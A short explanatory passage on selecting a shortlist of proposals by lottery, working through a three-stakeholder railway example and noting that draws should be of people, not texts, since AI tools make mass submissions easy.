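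A group could choose its shortlist by lottery. Suppose the three railway stakeholders each propose their ideal point, a random draw picks two of these, and all three stakeholders vote. If 50 is drawn, it wins. If 30 and 100 are drawn, 30 wins, because the stakeholder at 50 prefers it. The result is 50 two-thirds of the time and 30 otherwise. A lottery is unbiased, but it is as likely to discard a good proposal as a bad one. It should draw people rather than texts, since a stakeholder with an AI system can easily submit 1,000 versions of the same proposal.
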